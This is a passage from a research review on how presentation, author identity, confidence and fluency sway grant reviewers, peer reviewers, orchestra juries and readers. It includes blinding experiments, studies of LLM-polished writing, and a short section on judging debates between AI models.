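A small style effect has more influence when reviewers disagree about the substance. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree at all about which applications were better, or even about what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses deserved. Pier and colleagues concluded that the result depended more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

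Reviewers may still be able to tell good proposals from bad ones. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) points out that all 25 applications had already won funding. Like the finalists in Tsay's music study, they may have been too close in quality to tell apart. When Erosheva and colleagues analyzed scores for the full range of applications at two organizations, they found reliability above 0.6, meaning that more than 60% of the variation in scores came from differences between applications.

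A single reviewer is much less reliable than a panel. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of one reviewer's score was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder, while for the average score of an application it was between 0.50 and 0.65. The usual formula for the reliability $R$ of an average over $n$ reviewers, each with reliability $r$, is

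$$R = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

At the funder with the least reliable reviewers, $r$ was 0.18 and an application had about 4.6 reviews, which gives a combined reliability of 0.50. That funder would need 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

A rough calculation shows that when scores are this noisy, even a small effect of style could matter a lot. Suppose one reviewer's reliability is 0.2. An application that is one standard deviation better than average, in the combined opinion of all possible reviewers, then scores only $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45, standard deviations higher with that reviewer. Editing raised the economics papers' scores by 0.2 standard deviations. If it did the same for a grant application, the gain would be equivalent to nearly half a standard deviation of quality, which is the difference between an average application and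 one that is better than two-thirds of the field. Nobody has measured this effect in a real grant competition, though, and the economists read much faster than grant reviewers do.

Adding reviewers would reduce the noise without removing the style effect. Averaging cancels whatever is peculiar to each reviewer, such as a bad mood or a dislike of one method, but if all of them prefer fluent prose, that preference stays in the average. The shared preference also raises measured reliability because it makes their scores more alike, so a panel can be very consistent and still reward presentation.

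Reviewers with more expertise don't necessarily agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists chosen for their knowledge of a topic to agree more than general panel members, but found that they disagreed somewhat more. Some of this disagreement may be useful, since specialists can notice different problems in the same proposal. But a funder cannot count on specialists to agree about a proposal's substance.

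The funders in these studies accepted only a minority of proposals, so the difficult choices are among fairly strong applications. Erosheva and colleagues found that agreement between reviewers is likely to disappear in that range. Good prose is unlikely to get a weak idea funded, but it may well secure funding for an application near the cutoff.

### When polish becomes cheap

Good prose used to take time and skill, so it was some evidence that the author was careful. Suppose half of all research teams are careful, and that 80% of the careful teams and 30% of the careless ones write polished papers. A reader who sees a polished paper can then be 73% confident that a careful team wrote it. If language models raise those shares to 95% and 90%, the reader should be only 51% confident, barely above the 50% they would start with before seeing the paper. A reader who still trusts polish as much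 as before will overrate most of the careless teams.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for a change like this in 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then searched newer abstracts for the words it tended to use. They measured the writing's complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and the paper's quality by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024.

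Among papers with no sign of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to have been published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely. Promotional language showed the same reversal, which also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

Complex writing went with success in Kusumegi and colleagues' study, while the economists in Feld and colleagues' study preferred papers that editors had made easier to read. Both findings can hold because Kusumegi and colleagues compared different papers, whereas Feld and colleagues compared two versions of the same paper. People with stronger results may have more complicated things to explain, so complexity can be a sign of good research without helping an author who adds it to a given paper.

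Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. This is hard to establish from their data because they measure quality by reviewers' verdicts, and papers that had fooled the reviewers would have been accepted. The data fit two explanations for the rejections. The reviewers may have seen that the research was weak despite the prose, or they may have recognized the prose as AI-written and marked the paper down regardless of its merits, which would be a presentation effect in the opposite direction.

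It is also unclear why the relationship reversed instead of fading away, as in the example of the careful and careless teams. Careful authors may rework the model's text to make it plainer, while hasty authors leave it alone. The most complex AI-assisted papers would then come mainly from hasty authors. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their method almost certainly misses authors who edit the model's text heavily. They also cannot rule out that researchers who took up AI differed from the rest in other ways, and their data end in mid-2024, before much more capable models arrived.

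Reviewers also have more to read. After researchers began using AI, they posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar researchers who hadn't, depending on the archive. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on the writing will turn to the author's reputation and university, which would replace a presentation effect with an identity effect.

Using language models to polish prose may make verdicts fairer for some authors. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analyzed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024 while sentence structure became simpler. The change was greatest among scholars working where English is not the native language. The study did not test whether the quality of the research changed. But if reviewers had been marking good work down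 for awkward English, fixing the English removes a source of error. Whether judges become more accurate depends on how much of the old difference in polish came from care and how much from being a native speaker.

Hiring gives some idea of what employers lose when writing stops being a signal of ability. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for individual jobs. Before language models, employers would pay more for a worker whose cover letter was tailored to the job, and afterwards they would not. Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the market to simulate what would happen if letters revealed nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation describes an extreme case, not the actual market, but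 its employers made worse hires even though they were right to stop trusting the letters, because they had nothing as good to replace them.

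## Does hiding the author make judges attend to substance?

Journals and funders often hide the author's name to make reviewing fairer. This addresses identity effects, but the wording gap in the Gates Foundation's anonymous proposals suggests that it doesn't remove presentation effects. Blinding might still change how much presentation matters, since reviewers who aren't thinking about the author may read the argument more closely or rely more on the prose.

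### One paper under different names

An author's name can have a very large effect on how reviewers judge a paper. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 people to review the paper, and each reviewer received a version that named Smith, Inoua or no author. The paper had never appeared online, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

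The main comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, which means that the name could not affect who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher on all six specific questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures were appropriate.

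This result comes from a single paper, and few pairs of authors differ so much in fame. The harm to unknown authors may also be smaller in ordinary reviewing, where the invitation often names the author. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review judged more leniently, and his disadvantage compared with an anonymous paper was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained.

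Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied a more typical range of authors. They randomly split a computer science conference's reviewers into two groups and showed authors' names and institutions to only one. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group. The researchers then checked whether reviewers who saw the names favored certain papers more than the blinded reviewers' scores would predict.

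When reviewers could see who wrote a paper, a famous author multiplied the odds of a favorable review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company, such as Google or Microsoft, by 2.10. A paper with an otherwise even chance of a favorable review would then have a 62%, 61% or 68% chance, respectively. Reviewers who saw the names gave similar scores on average to those who didn't, so the names changed which papers reviewers liked without making them more generous overall. Papers with a female author did slightly worse when reviewers saw the names, but that difference could be chance. It became statistically significant only when Tomkins and colleagues combined it with earlier experiments.

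These multipliers are less secure than the results for Smith and Inoua. Reviewers had some choice over which papers they read, and those who could see names were more likely to ask for papers from top institutions. The measure of quality was also weak. It came from the blinded reviewers, whose scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, which implies a reliability of about 0.55 for the average of two reviewers. If papers from Google really are better, the blinded pair will miss part of the difference, and the pair who saw names may notice that part in the text. The analysis would then attribute to Google's name an effect that came from the paper.

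Results from other experiments differ on which authors benefit when reviewers see their names. In one, described by Tomkins and colleagues, Okike and colleagues sent reviewers for an orthopedics journal an invented study credited to two past presidents of the surgeons' academy. Reviewers who saw the names were significantly more favorable. But in Rebecca Blank's experiment with 1,498 economics papers, authors at top institutions did not do significantly better when their names were shown, while authors at middle-ranking ones did better.

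### When the applicant is part of the case

In a grant application, the applicant's identity is partly substance, because the money pays for future work and a skilled team is more likely to complete it. The NIH tells its reviewers to consider the investigators and their institution, so a reviewer who weighs a track record is following instructions.

In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (2021), Nakamura, Mann and colleagues tested blinding on 1,200 real NIH applications, 400 from Black scientists and 800 from white scientists. Staff removed names, institutions and other identifying details. Three new reviewers scored the original version of each application and three others scored the redacted one, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst.

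In the main comparison, which matched Black and white applicants on earlier scores, career stage and other features, redaction worsened white applicants' average score from 3.89 to 4.05 but barely changed Black applicants' average, which went from 4.13 to 4.17. The gap fell by about half, from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations. However, the test Nakamura and colleagues had preregistered gave a p-value of 0.17, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference in redaction's effect at least this large about one time in six. A second comparison, with randomly chosen white applicants, was statistically significant, but they had not preregistered it.

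They offer two explanations for the worse scores. Reviewers may have been giving well-known applicants too much credit, in which case redaction removed a bias. Or redaction may have damaged the applications, because a leading expert in a technique might leave out details of the method, expecting reviewers to recognize the name and assume competence. If so, applicants would supply the missing details once they knew that reviewing was anonymous, and the effect would disappear.

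Another group gave NIH applications invented names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* reports that they found "little to no race or gender bias", although some reviewers may have guessed the study's purpose. An invented name carries no reputation, so this result fits the idea that reviewers respond more to a scientist's standing than to race as such. But the two are connected, since white scientists are more likely to be well established.

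Redaction also did not hide every applicant. Reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 21.6% of the redacted reviews, guessed wrongly in 6.1%, and didn't guess in the rest. Scientists work on narrow topics and cite their own papers, which makes some of them easy to recognize. Software can do better than the NIH reviewers did. Tomkins and colleagues cite work by Hill and Provost in which a program identified who wrote a paper 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Blinding is therefore least reliable for prolific authors, whose names probably sway reviewers most.

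Reviewers in the NIH experiment also rated how organized, well written and easy to follow each application was, and each extra point on that rating went with an overall score about half a point better. The analysis included redacted applications, so hiding names did not stop good writing and good scores from going together. But the same reviewers gave both ratings, and they rated the writing after scoring the science, so some may have praised the writing because they liked the project.

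### Anonymous proposals for the Hubble telescope

Hubble's review process offers a rare description of what reviewers discuss once the names are removed. In *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, Reid (2014) found that men's proposals for observing time had succeeded more often than women's in every round examined, with average success rates of 23% and 19%. The difference in any single year could have been chance, but the consistent pattern suggested that it was real.

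The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs the review, first made applicants' names less prominent by taking them off the front page, then replacing first names with initials, then listing the team alphabetically. In 2018 it removed the names and told applicants to write so that reviewers could not identify them. It calls this dual-anonymous review because applicants do not know who the reviewers are either.

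In the first anonymous round of Hubble proposals, women succeeded 8.7% of the time and men 8.0% (Strolger and Natarajan, *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*, 2019). Mother Jones' *What Happens When You Double Blind Astronomers?* (2018) gives the counts as 12 successes out of 138 for women and 28 out of 351 for men. With one fewer success for women, both rates would have been 8.0%. STScI's *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* describes the round's timing and limited focus as one-offs, which makes it hard to compare with earlier years.

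Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, analyzed 15,545 proposals from 16 rounds. After adjusting for each round's overall success rate, they found that the gap between men's and women's success rates fell from about five percentage points to about two. The evidence for a change is borderline (p = 0.045). They counted the last five rounds as anonymous, although only the final one hid names completely. According to STScI slides, the earlier, partial steps had no significant impact on outcomes. *Picture an Astronomer* (2025) cites this analysis as showing that anonymity effectively removed the gap, but Johnson and Kirk still found a statistically significant advantage for men.

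The discussions seem to have changed more clearly. Johnson and Kirk watched the panels in 2017 and noticed that reviewers spent much of their time on applicants' track records. Natarajan, who chaired the anonymous review the following year, heard no mention of who the applicants might be and thought the discussions went deeper into the science. One reviewer reportedly did wonder who a team was, to judge whether it had access to other data, and the panel realized that the proposal should have said what data the team would use. After ranking the proposals, panels could look at the names to check expertise, but most chose not to.

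This is the most direct evidence here that blinding can turn attention towards substance, but it comes from two people who helped run the new system. That system also gave each panel a "leveler", a staff member who could stop the conversation if it drifted from the science to the scientists. Levelers might have improved the discussion even if the names had been visible.

### Auditions behind a screen

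From the 1970s, most major American orchestras began to audition players behind a screen, at least in the first round, and some laid carpet to muffle footsteps. This hides a player's name and sex, but also facial expression, dress and gesture. Unlike anonymous paper reviewing, it therefore removes part of the delivery. Players are also harder to recognize than authors, because they perform set pieces for only five or ten minutes.

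*Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) uses audition records from eight orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians. In the raw records, women did worse relative to men when there was a screen. Goldin and Rouse suggest, but could not confirm, that screens encouraged more women to audition, including some weaker players. They therefore compared how the same people did with and without a screen. The table gives the estimated change in women's chance of advancing, relative to men's, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

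| Round | Effect of the screen, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, with no semifinal to follow | +11 | −2 to +24 |
| Preliminary, followed by a semifinal | −3 | −52 to +47 |
| Semifinal | −24 | −50 to +3 |
| Final | +33 | −2 to +69 |

All four ranges include zero. The estimate for finals is based on only 67 performances, by musicians who had played in finals both with and without a screen. Goldin and Rouse suggest, after the fact, that juries may have favored women in semifinals when they could see them. Their estimates for hiring were positive but also statistically insignificant. They acknowledged these problems but argued that the evidence as a whole still pointed to a benefit for women.

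Goldin and Rouse's famous claim that a screen raises a woman's chance of advancing by 50% applies only to certain preliminary rounds. It may come from their figures for women who auditioned both ways, who advanced 19.3% of the time without a screen and 28.6% with one. The Japan Times' *blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) reports that the statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out how they had calculated the 50%. He called the data "too noisy to form any strong conclusions" in a blog post quoted in The College Fix's *New research pokes holes in famous study on gender bias*.

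*Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, a critical blog post, notes that only one of eight tests in the main analysis passed the usual threshold, with a p-value of 0.042. A standard correction for running eight tests raises that to about 0.33. The post is right that the study contains no firm statistical evidence of a benefit. But as The Japan Times notes, noisy data do not rule out an effect, and the ranges in the table are wide enough to include a large one.

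Later work adds some support. *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) estimates from membership lists that orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians when they used screens, after allowing for trends over time. The study had no data on who auditioned, so some of the increase may have come from more Asian musicians applying.

It is still plausible that screens helped women. Several well-known conductors had said openly that women were worse players, and a jury can't act on that belief if it doesn't know who is a woman. But the size of any benefit is unknown, and the 50% figure is not an established result. The records also don't show whether juries paid less attention to stage manner, because Goldin and Rouse compared men with women, not expressive players with restrained ones.

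### More accurate, or only different?

Hiding the author can make a verdict fairer without making it more accurate. Nobody knows whether the paper by Smith and Inoua deserved rejection, so the experiment cannot show which group of reviewers judged it most accurately. The NIH experiment has the same limitation, because Nakamura and colleagues did not compare the scores with what the projects later achieved.

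A name can help a reviewer who reads imperfectly. Suppose papers by well-known authors are half a standard deviation better on average, and a reviewer's reading has a reliability of 0.38. The best estimate of a paper's quality then gives 38% of the weight to the reading and 62% to the average for that kind of author, so seeing a well-known name should raise the estimate by 0.31 standard deviations (62% of 0.5). A reviewer who can't see the name will make larger errors on average, although an excellent paper by an unknown author will tend to be rated higher.

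This doesn't justify everything that Smith's reviewers did. An editor already knows who wrote a paper and asks reviewers for information that the name can't provide. If a reviewer's main reason for saying that the data support the conclusions is that the author is a laureate, the editor learns little from the review. Past favoritism can also help an author build the reputation that leads to more favorable reviews.

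An experiment by Peters and Ceci, which Tomkins and colleagues summarize, came closer to having a known answer. With the authors' permission, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve papers to the journals that had already published them, using false names and obscure institutions. Editors or reviewers recognized three. Of the other nine, the journals rejected eight, often citing serious flaws in the methods. If the standard had stayed the same, at least one of the two verdicts on each of those eight papers must have been wrong. But the second reviewers may have been more accurate, and a journal that rejects most submissions might have rejected many of these under their original names too.

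Equal success rates don't measure accuracy either. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) compares Hubble with XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope whose reviewers know who the applicants are. Because the two telescopes' gender gaps are similar after Hubble's switch to blinded review, the paper suggests that XMM-Newton's choices are close to the best available science. A lottery would also give men and women similar success rates while choosing no better than chance. To find out whether blinding improves accuracy, researchers would need to randomly assign proposals to blinded or ordinary review and compare the results of the projects each method chose.

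### When both contestants are the same model

Blinding would remove little from a debate between two copies of one model, because "Alice" and "Bob" are arbitrary labels with no career or reputation behind them. If developers also assign the honest side at random, the judge can't infer from Alice's past wins whether she is right this time. The judge is already like a reviewer of anonymous papers, and style can still sway the verdict.

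The names would matter if the contestants were different models. A judge who knew that one answer came from a highly regarded system might defer to it, much as reviewers deferred to Smith, and hiding the system's name would help. Roles can have the same effect. A judge who learns that the proposer is usually right has a reason to side with it, even when the critic has found a real mistake. Developers could hide the role labels, but the judge could probably still tell from the text which model was defending the answer.

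To hide style as well, developers would have to change what the judge reads, for instance by having another system rewrite both sides in the same plain prose. That is a different safeguard from blinding, and it could remove details that the argument needs, as redaction may have done at the NIH.

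## Why are competent judges moved by presentation?

The economists who preferred the edited papers were experienced referees, and the accelerators that funded lively founders had money at stake, so ignorance and indifference are not obvious explanations. Psychologists have proposed several others. Judges may mistake ease of reading for truth, take confidence as a sign of knowledge, defer to outward signs of expertise, or go by appearances because checking the content is too much work. They may also be reasoning sensibly, if good presentation usually accompanies good content. The correct explanation matters because a remedy for one may not work for another.

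### Mistaking ease for truth

Fluency is how easily a person takes something in. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people notice the feeling of ease more than its source. A claim may be easy to follow because the argument for it is coherent, which is some reason to believe it. But it may also be easy to follow because the reader saw it yesterday, which is not a reason to believe it.

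Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether people are more likely to believe a statement simply because it is easier to read. They showed 229 students statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, some in highly visible colors (red or blue) and others in less visible colors such as yellow. Students judged the highly visible statements true more often, but the difference was only about 0.13 standard deviations and may not be real. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two similar experiments online and found that people read the high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them.

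The evidence that repetition makes claims more believable is much stronger. In the usual experiment, people read a list of obscure claims and later judge the truth of those claims mixed with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with about 31,000 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with null results were missing, it found that repetition raised ratings of truth by 0.37 standard deviations, with no clear difference between true and false claims. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) repeated statements up to 27 times, and belief kept rising. For comparison, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) found that people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than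 false news. The studies used different materials, but a claim's substance seems to affect belief about three times as much as repetition does.

Judges of proposals or papers rarely see the same sentence 27 times, so studies of wording are closer to their situation than studies of repetition. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, took excerpts from graduate school application essays and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a computer thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), students gave the originals an average of 0.67 and the altered versions −2.1. Clumsy substitutions might explain the lower ratings, so Oppenheimer also replaced words in a sociology abstract with shorter synonyms. This raised the author's rated intelligence from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7.

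These experiments had between 27 and 85 participants each, and some of the statistics are weaker than reported. The figures given for the three versions of the application essays produce a p-value of about 0.09, not below 0.05 as stated, although the overall trend from simple to complex is significant at the 0.05 level. Feld and colleagues' experiment with professional editors is better evidence that clearer prose raises readers' opinions of the content.

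Oppenheimer's last experiment is the most informative about the cause. He printed an application essay on a printer low on toner. Students who read the streaky copy rated the author as more intelligent than students who read a clean copy did, 5.0 against 4.0. Presumably they knew the printer had made the essay hard to read and overcorrected for it. In an earlier experiment, an ugly font with no such obvious explanation lowered the rating. The toner experiment had only 27 students and needs repeating, but it suggests that ease of reading misleads people mainly when they can't see where it comes from.

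Fluent speech has a similar effect on opinions of a speaker. In a 2013 experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, a lecturer gave the same talk twice, once standing upright and speaking clearly, and once hunched over notes with awkward pauses. Students who saw the fluent version believed they had learned more, but they had not. Witherby and Carpenter's *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning* (2022) reports that other experiments, with one exception, have found the same result with different topics and lecturers.

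Witherby and Carpenter then tested the effect of delivery online with 112 students and again with 214, using narrated slides. Both times, students rated the smooth lecturer as more knowledgeable and more effective, and reported learning more. Neither their test scores nor their predictions of those scores differed significantly, and in the larger experiment the test scores were almost identical, at about 56% and 55%. Delivery affected students' opinions of the lecturer more than it affected their predictions, which they knew would soon be compared with their actual scores. Blurring the slides had no clear effect on opinions of the lecturer, which fits the toner result, since students could see that the fault was technical.

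### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

A speaker's confidence is useful information if the speaker is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme figures than the results justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought that adviser knew more and, in the last experiment, had been right more often. Price and Stone call the assumption that more confident people know more the confidence heuristic.

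The preference for confidence weakens when people discover mistakes. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which people read testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. According to The Psychologist, they believed the confident witness more until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then found the unsure witness more credible. The mistake shows that the confident witness's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, which lowers trust in the rest of their testimony, whereas the unsure witness had already signalled that they might be wrong.

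MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found the same pattern when people chose between opposing witnesses. People also considered whether a witness had been right to feel sure, so neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. The confidence heuristic therefore seems to be a starting assumption that people revise once they have evidence about a particular speaker.

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that confident but inaccurate advisers had little credibility when people could see their record. When feedback was unavailable or cost something to obtain, people relied on confidence instead. An adviser can therefore benefit from overconfidence even when people could check the record, if nobody does.

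Confidence can also become less informative without any dishonesty. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe police officers who told a hesitant witness that the witness had clearly picked the right suspect. The witness was more confident when next asked, and by the trial the jury saw an honest person making a mistaken identification with great conviction. The jurors could not know that part of that conviction came from the officers and not from memory.

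### Borrowed authority

Speakers can also seem knowledgeable by using the titles and vocabulary of a respected field. In the classic demonstration, *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on mathematical game theory in medical education. They introduced him as Dr Myron Fox, an authority on the subject, and coached him to be warm and funny while contradicting himself and talking nonsense. The audiences, which included psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers, mostly rated him well.

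The experiment had no comparison lecture, so it cannot separate the effects of the title, the jokes, and the politeness of people filling in a form. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original film to new groups of students, who also rated it highly. But when asked directly, the students did not think they had learned much. They had enjoyed the lecture without being fooled about its content. The usual moral, that charm can pass nonsense off as knowledge, therefore goes beyond the evidence.

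Experiments on irrelevant jargon give firmer evidence because they compare the same explanation with and without it. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an added remark about brain areas. The remark explained nothing, but it made bad explanations more satisfying to ordinary readers and to students taking a neuroscience course, though not to experts. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found the same effect of superfluous neuroscience in several experiments.

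Eriksson (2012), in *The Nonsense Math Effect*, showed people with postgraduate degrees two abstracts of research papers and added to one of them a sentence with an equation that had nothing to do with the study. Readers from fields such as the humanities and social sciences tended to rate the research higher with the equation, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. Postgraduate education alone therefore did not protect readers from being swayed by the equation.

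McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that a brain scan made readers think better of the reasoning in a science article, but ten later experiments with nearly 2,000 people found little or no effect (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013, *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image*). Other kinds of picture may still influence what people believe. *The photo-truthiness effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) describes research in which a photograph related to a claim made people more likely to believe it, even though the photograph proved nothing. The proposed cause is fluency, meaning that the photograph makes the claim easier to imagine. A brain scan may not do that for an article the reader already understands.

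### Judging without checking

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s, offers a more general explanation. Evaluating an argument takes effort. People make that effort when they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely more on cues such as the speaker's status or the number of arguments.

The best-known test is *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981). Students heard a proposal to require everyone to pass a comprehensive final exam in their major. The researchers varied whether the rule would start the next year or in ten years, whether the arguments were strong or weak, and whether the source was an expert commission or a class at a local high school. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have left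 before the rule began responded mainly to the source.

Attempts to replicate this research have had mixed results. The model predicts that people who enjoy thinking, a trait called need for cognition, should distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments. A large collaborative project, *Many Labs 3* (2016), found no sign of this. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) argued that its procedure had left out conditions the theory requires, such as long enough arguments, and found the effect when they restored those conditions. Their result supports the theory, but it also means that the effect disappears easily.

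The elaboration likelihood model fits the economists in Feld and colleagues' experiment, who had a few minutes for each paper. It fits less well with Price and Stone's last experiment, where students with a greater need for cognition seemed to have a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser. One possible reason is that thinking harder doesn't help when there is nothing to check. A student who thinks longer about two advisers' percentages may just come up with a better argument for trusting the bolder one. The model allows for this by letting cues bias careful thinking as well as replace it, but that makes it harder to say in advance what the model rules out.

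### Reading an imperfect signal well

Responding to presentation may still be rational, since presentation can be evidence of quality. In *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024) provide unusually direct support for this in written style. They collected 299 studies, nearly all from psychology, that other researchers had tried to repeat, and trained a program to predict from the wording which attempts had succeeded. Given one study that held up and one that did not, a program using only the original study's text would pick the one that held up about 70% of the time. A program using facts such as the sample size, the p-value and the authors' seniority did about equally well, and one using both did slightly better, at 72%.

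Studies that replicated tended to have detailed, complex and confident descriptions. Descriptions of the others tended to be vaguer and more positive, with more language of status and authority. Detail is therefore a good cue for readers to trust, but upbeat language may be a bad one. These are correlations from a fairly small set of studies, and some of the differences are in substance as well as style, since a detailed account of a method gives a reader more to check.

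People also seem able to learn how reliable a cue is. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people trust fluency because easy statements have usually been true in their experience. He trained participants on material in which false statements were easier to read, and afterwards they judged easy statements less true. Participants who learned this from color contrast also applied it to repeated statements. These results are hard to explain if ease feels like truth regardless of what a person has learned.

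A small calculation shows how a sensible judge would combine substance and presentation. Suppose quality has an average of zero and a variance of 1, and the judge gets one noisy reading of it from the content, $c$, and another from the presentation, $p$, with independent errors. Let $a$ and $b$ be the precision of each reading, meaning 1 divided by the variance of its error. The best estimate of quality is then

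$$\hat{q} = \frac{ac + bp}{1 + a + b}$$

If both readings are poor, each with a precision of 0.25, a presentation that looks one point better should raise the estimate by 0.17. If the judge can check the content well, so that $a$ is 4, the same presentation should raise it by only 0.05. If presentation stops carrying information, $b$ falls to zero and presentation should have no effect.

Real judges fall short of this. Hu and Ma's students and the Gates Foundation's reviewers gave weight to cues that did not predict better results. A sensible judge would also have ignored the faulty toner instead of favoring the texts printed with it. The most likely explanation is a mixture, in which people learn a reasonable habit from ordinary experience and then apply it where it no longer works, partly because they can't tell what caused the feeling they are relying on.

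### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations overlap when conditions stay the same, but they lead to different expectations when conditions change.

| Explanation | If checking becomes easier | If feedback arrives | If everyone can buy polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease feels like truth | Helps only judges who actually check | Judges can learn to distrust ease | Polished falsehoods gain until judges recognize the source of the polish |
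| Confidence implies knowledge | Overconfident speakers are easier to catch | Confident speakers lose more from a mistake than hesitant ones | Everyone sounds sure, and judges trust them too much until mistakes come out |
| Jargon implies expertise | Helps judges who know the borrowed field | Helps if it exposes the jargon as empty | Weak cases acquire jargon, and outsiders suffer most |
| Judges lack time or motive | The effect shrinks if they have a reason to check | Helps if mistakes give them that reason | Hurried judges remain easy to sway |
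| Judges use a valid signal | The effect shrinks but does not vanish | Judges give each cue the weight it deserves | The effect disappears |

The situation in the last column now occurs in practice, because language models have made polished writing easy to produce. The employers on Freelancer.com adjusted sensibly, while reviewers of AI-assisted papers may have overcorrected, like the students with the streaky copy. But the employers and reviewers both had some idea that machines could write the text, and a judge who does not suspect this has no reason to adjust.

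### When the effects shrink or grow

Expertise helps when it covers the point in dispute. The neuroscientists were not misled by the irrelevant neuroscience, nor the mathematically trained readers by the equation, while Dr Fox's audience were professionals in other fields. But people may not use even the relevant knowledge they have. Ye and colleagues report that repetition makes people more likely to believe false claims even when they know the right answer, and that paying them for accuracy does not remove the effect. Oppenheimer points out that experts may read technical terms easily and take their absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

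Whether people judge a claim's truth when they first see it seems to matter more than how long they think about it later. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, repetition raised belief by 0.47 standard deviations when people had only read the claims at first, but by 0.10, which could be zero, when they had judged each claim's truth. This protection seems to fade after about two days. Extra time for the final judgment made no reliable difference, and neither did a general warning that some claims might be false. The result for extra time counts against the simplest version of the limited-attention explanation, in which taking more time is enough to improve judgment.

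Specific corrections worked much better than general warnings. When experimenters told people after the first reading which claims were false, repetition made those claims less believable than new ones, by about 1.1 standard deviations. That estimate comes from only seven results, and the people in those experiments got the answer from someone who knew it. Labels on false claims, such as a note that fact-checkers disputed them, had no reliable effect.

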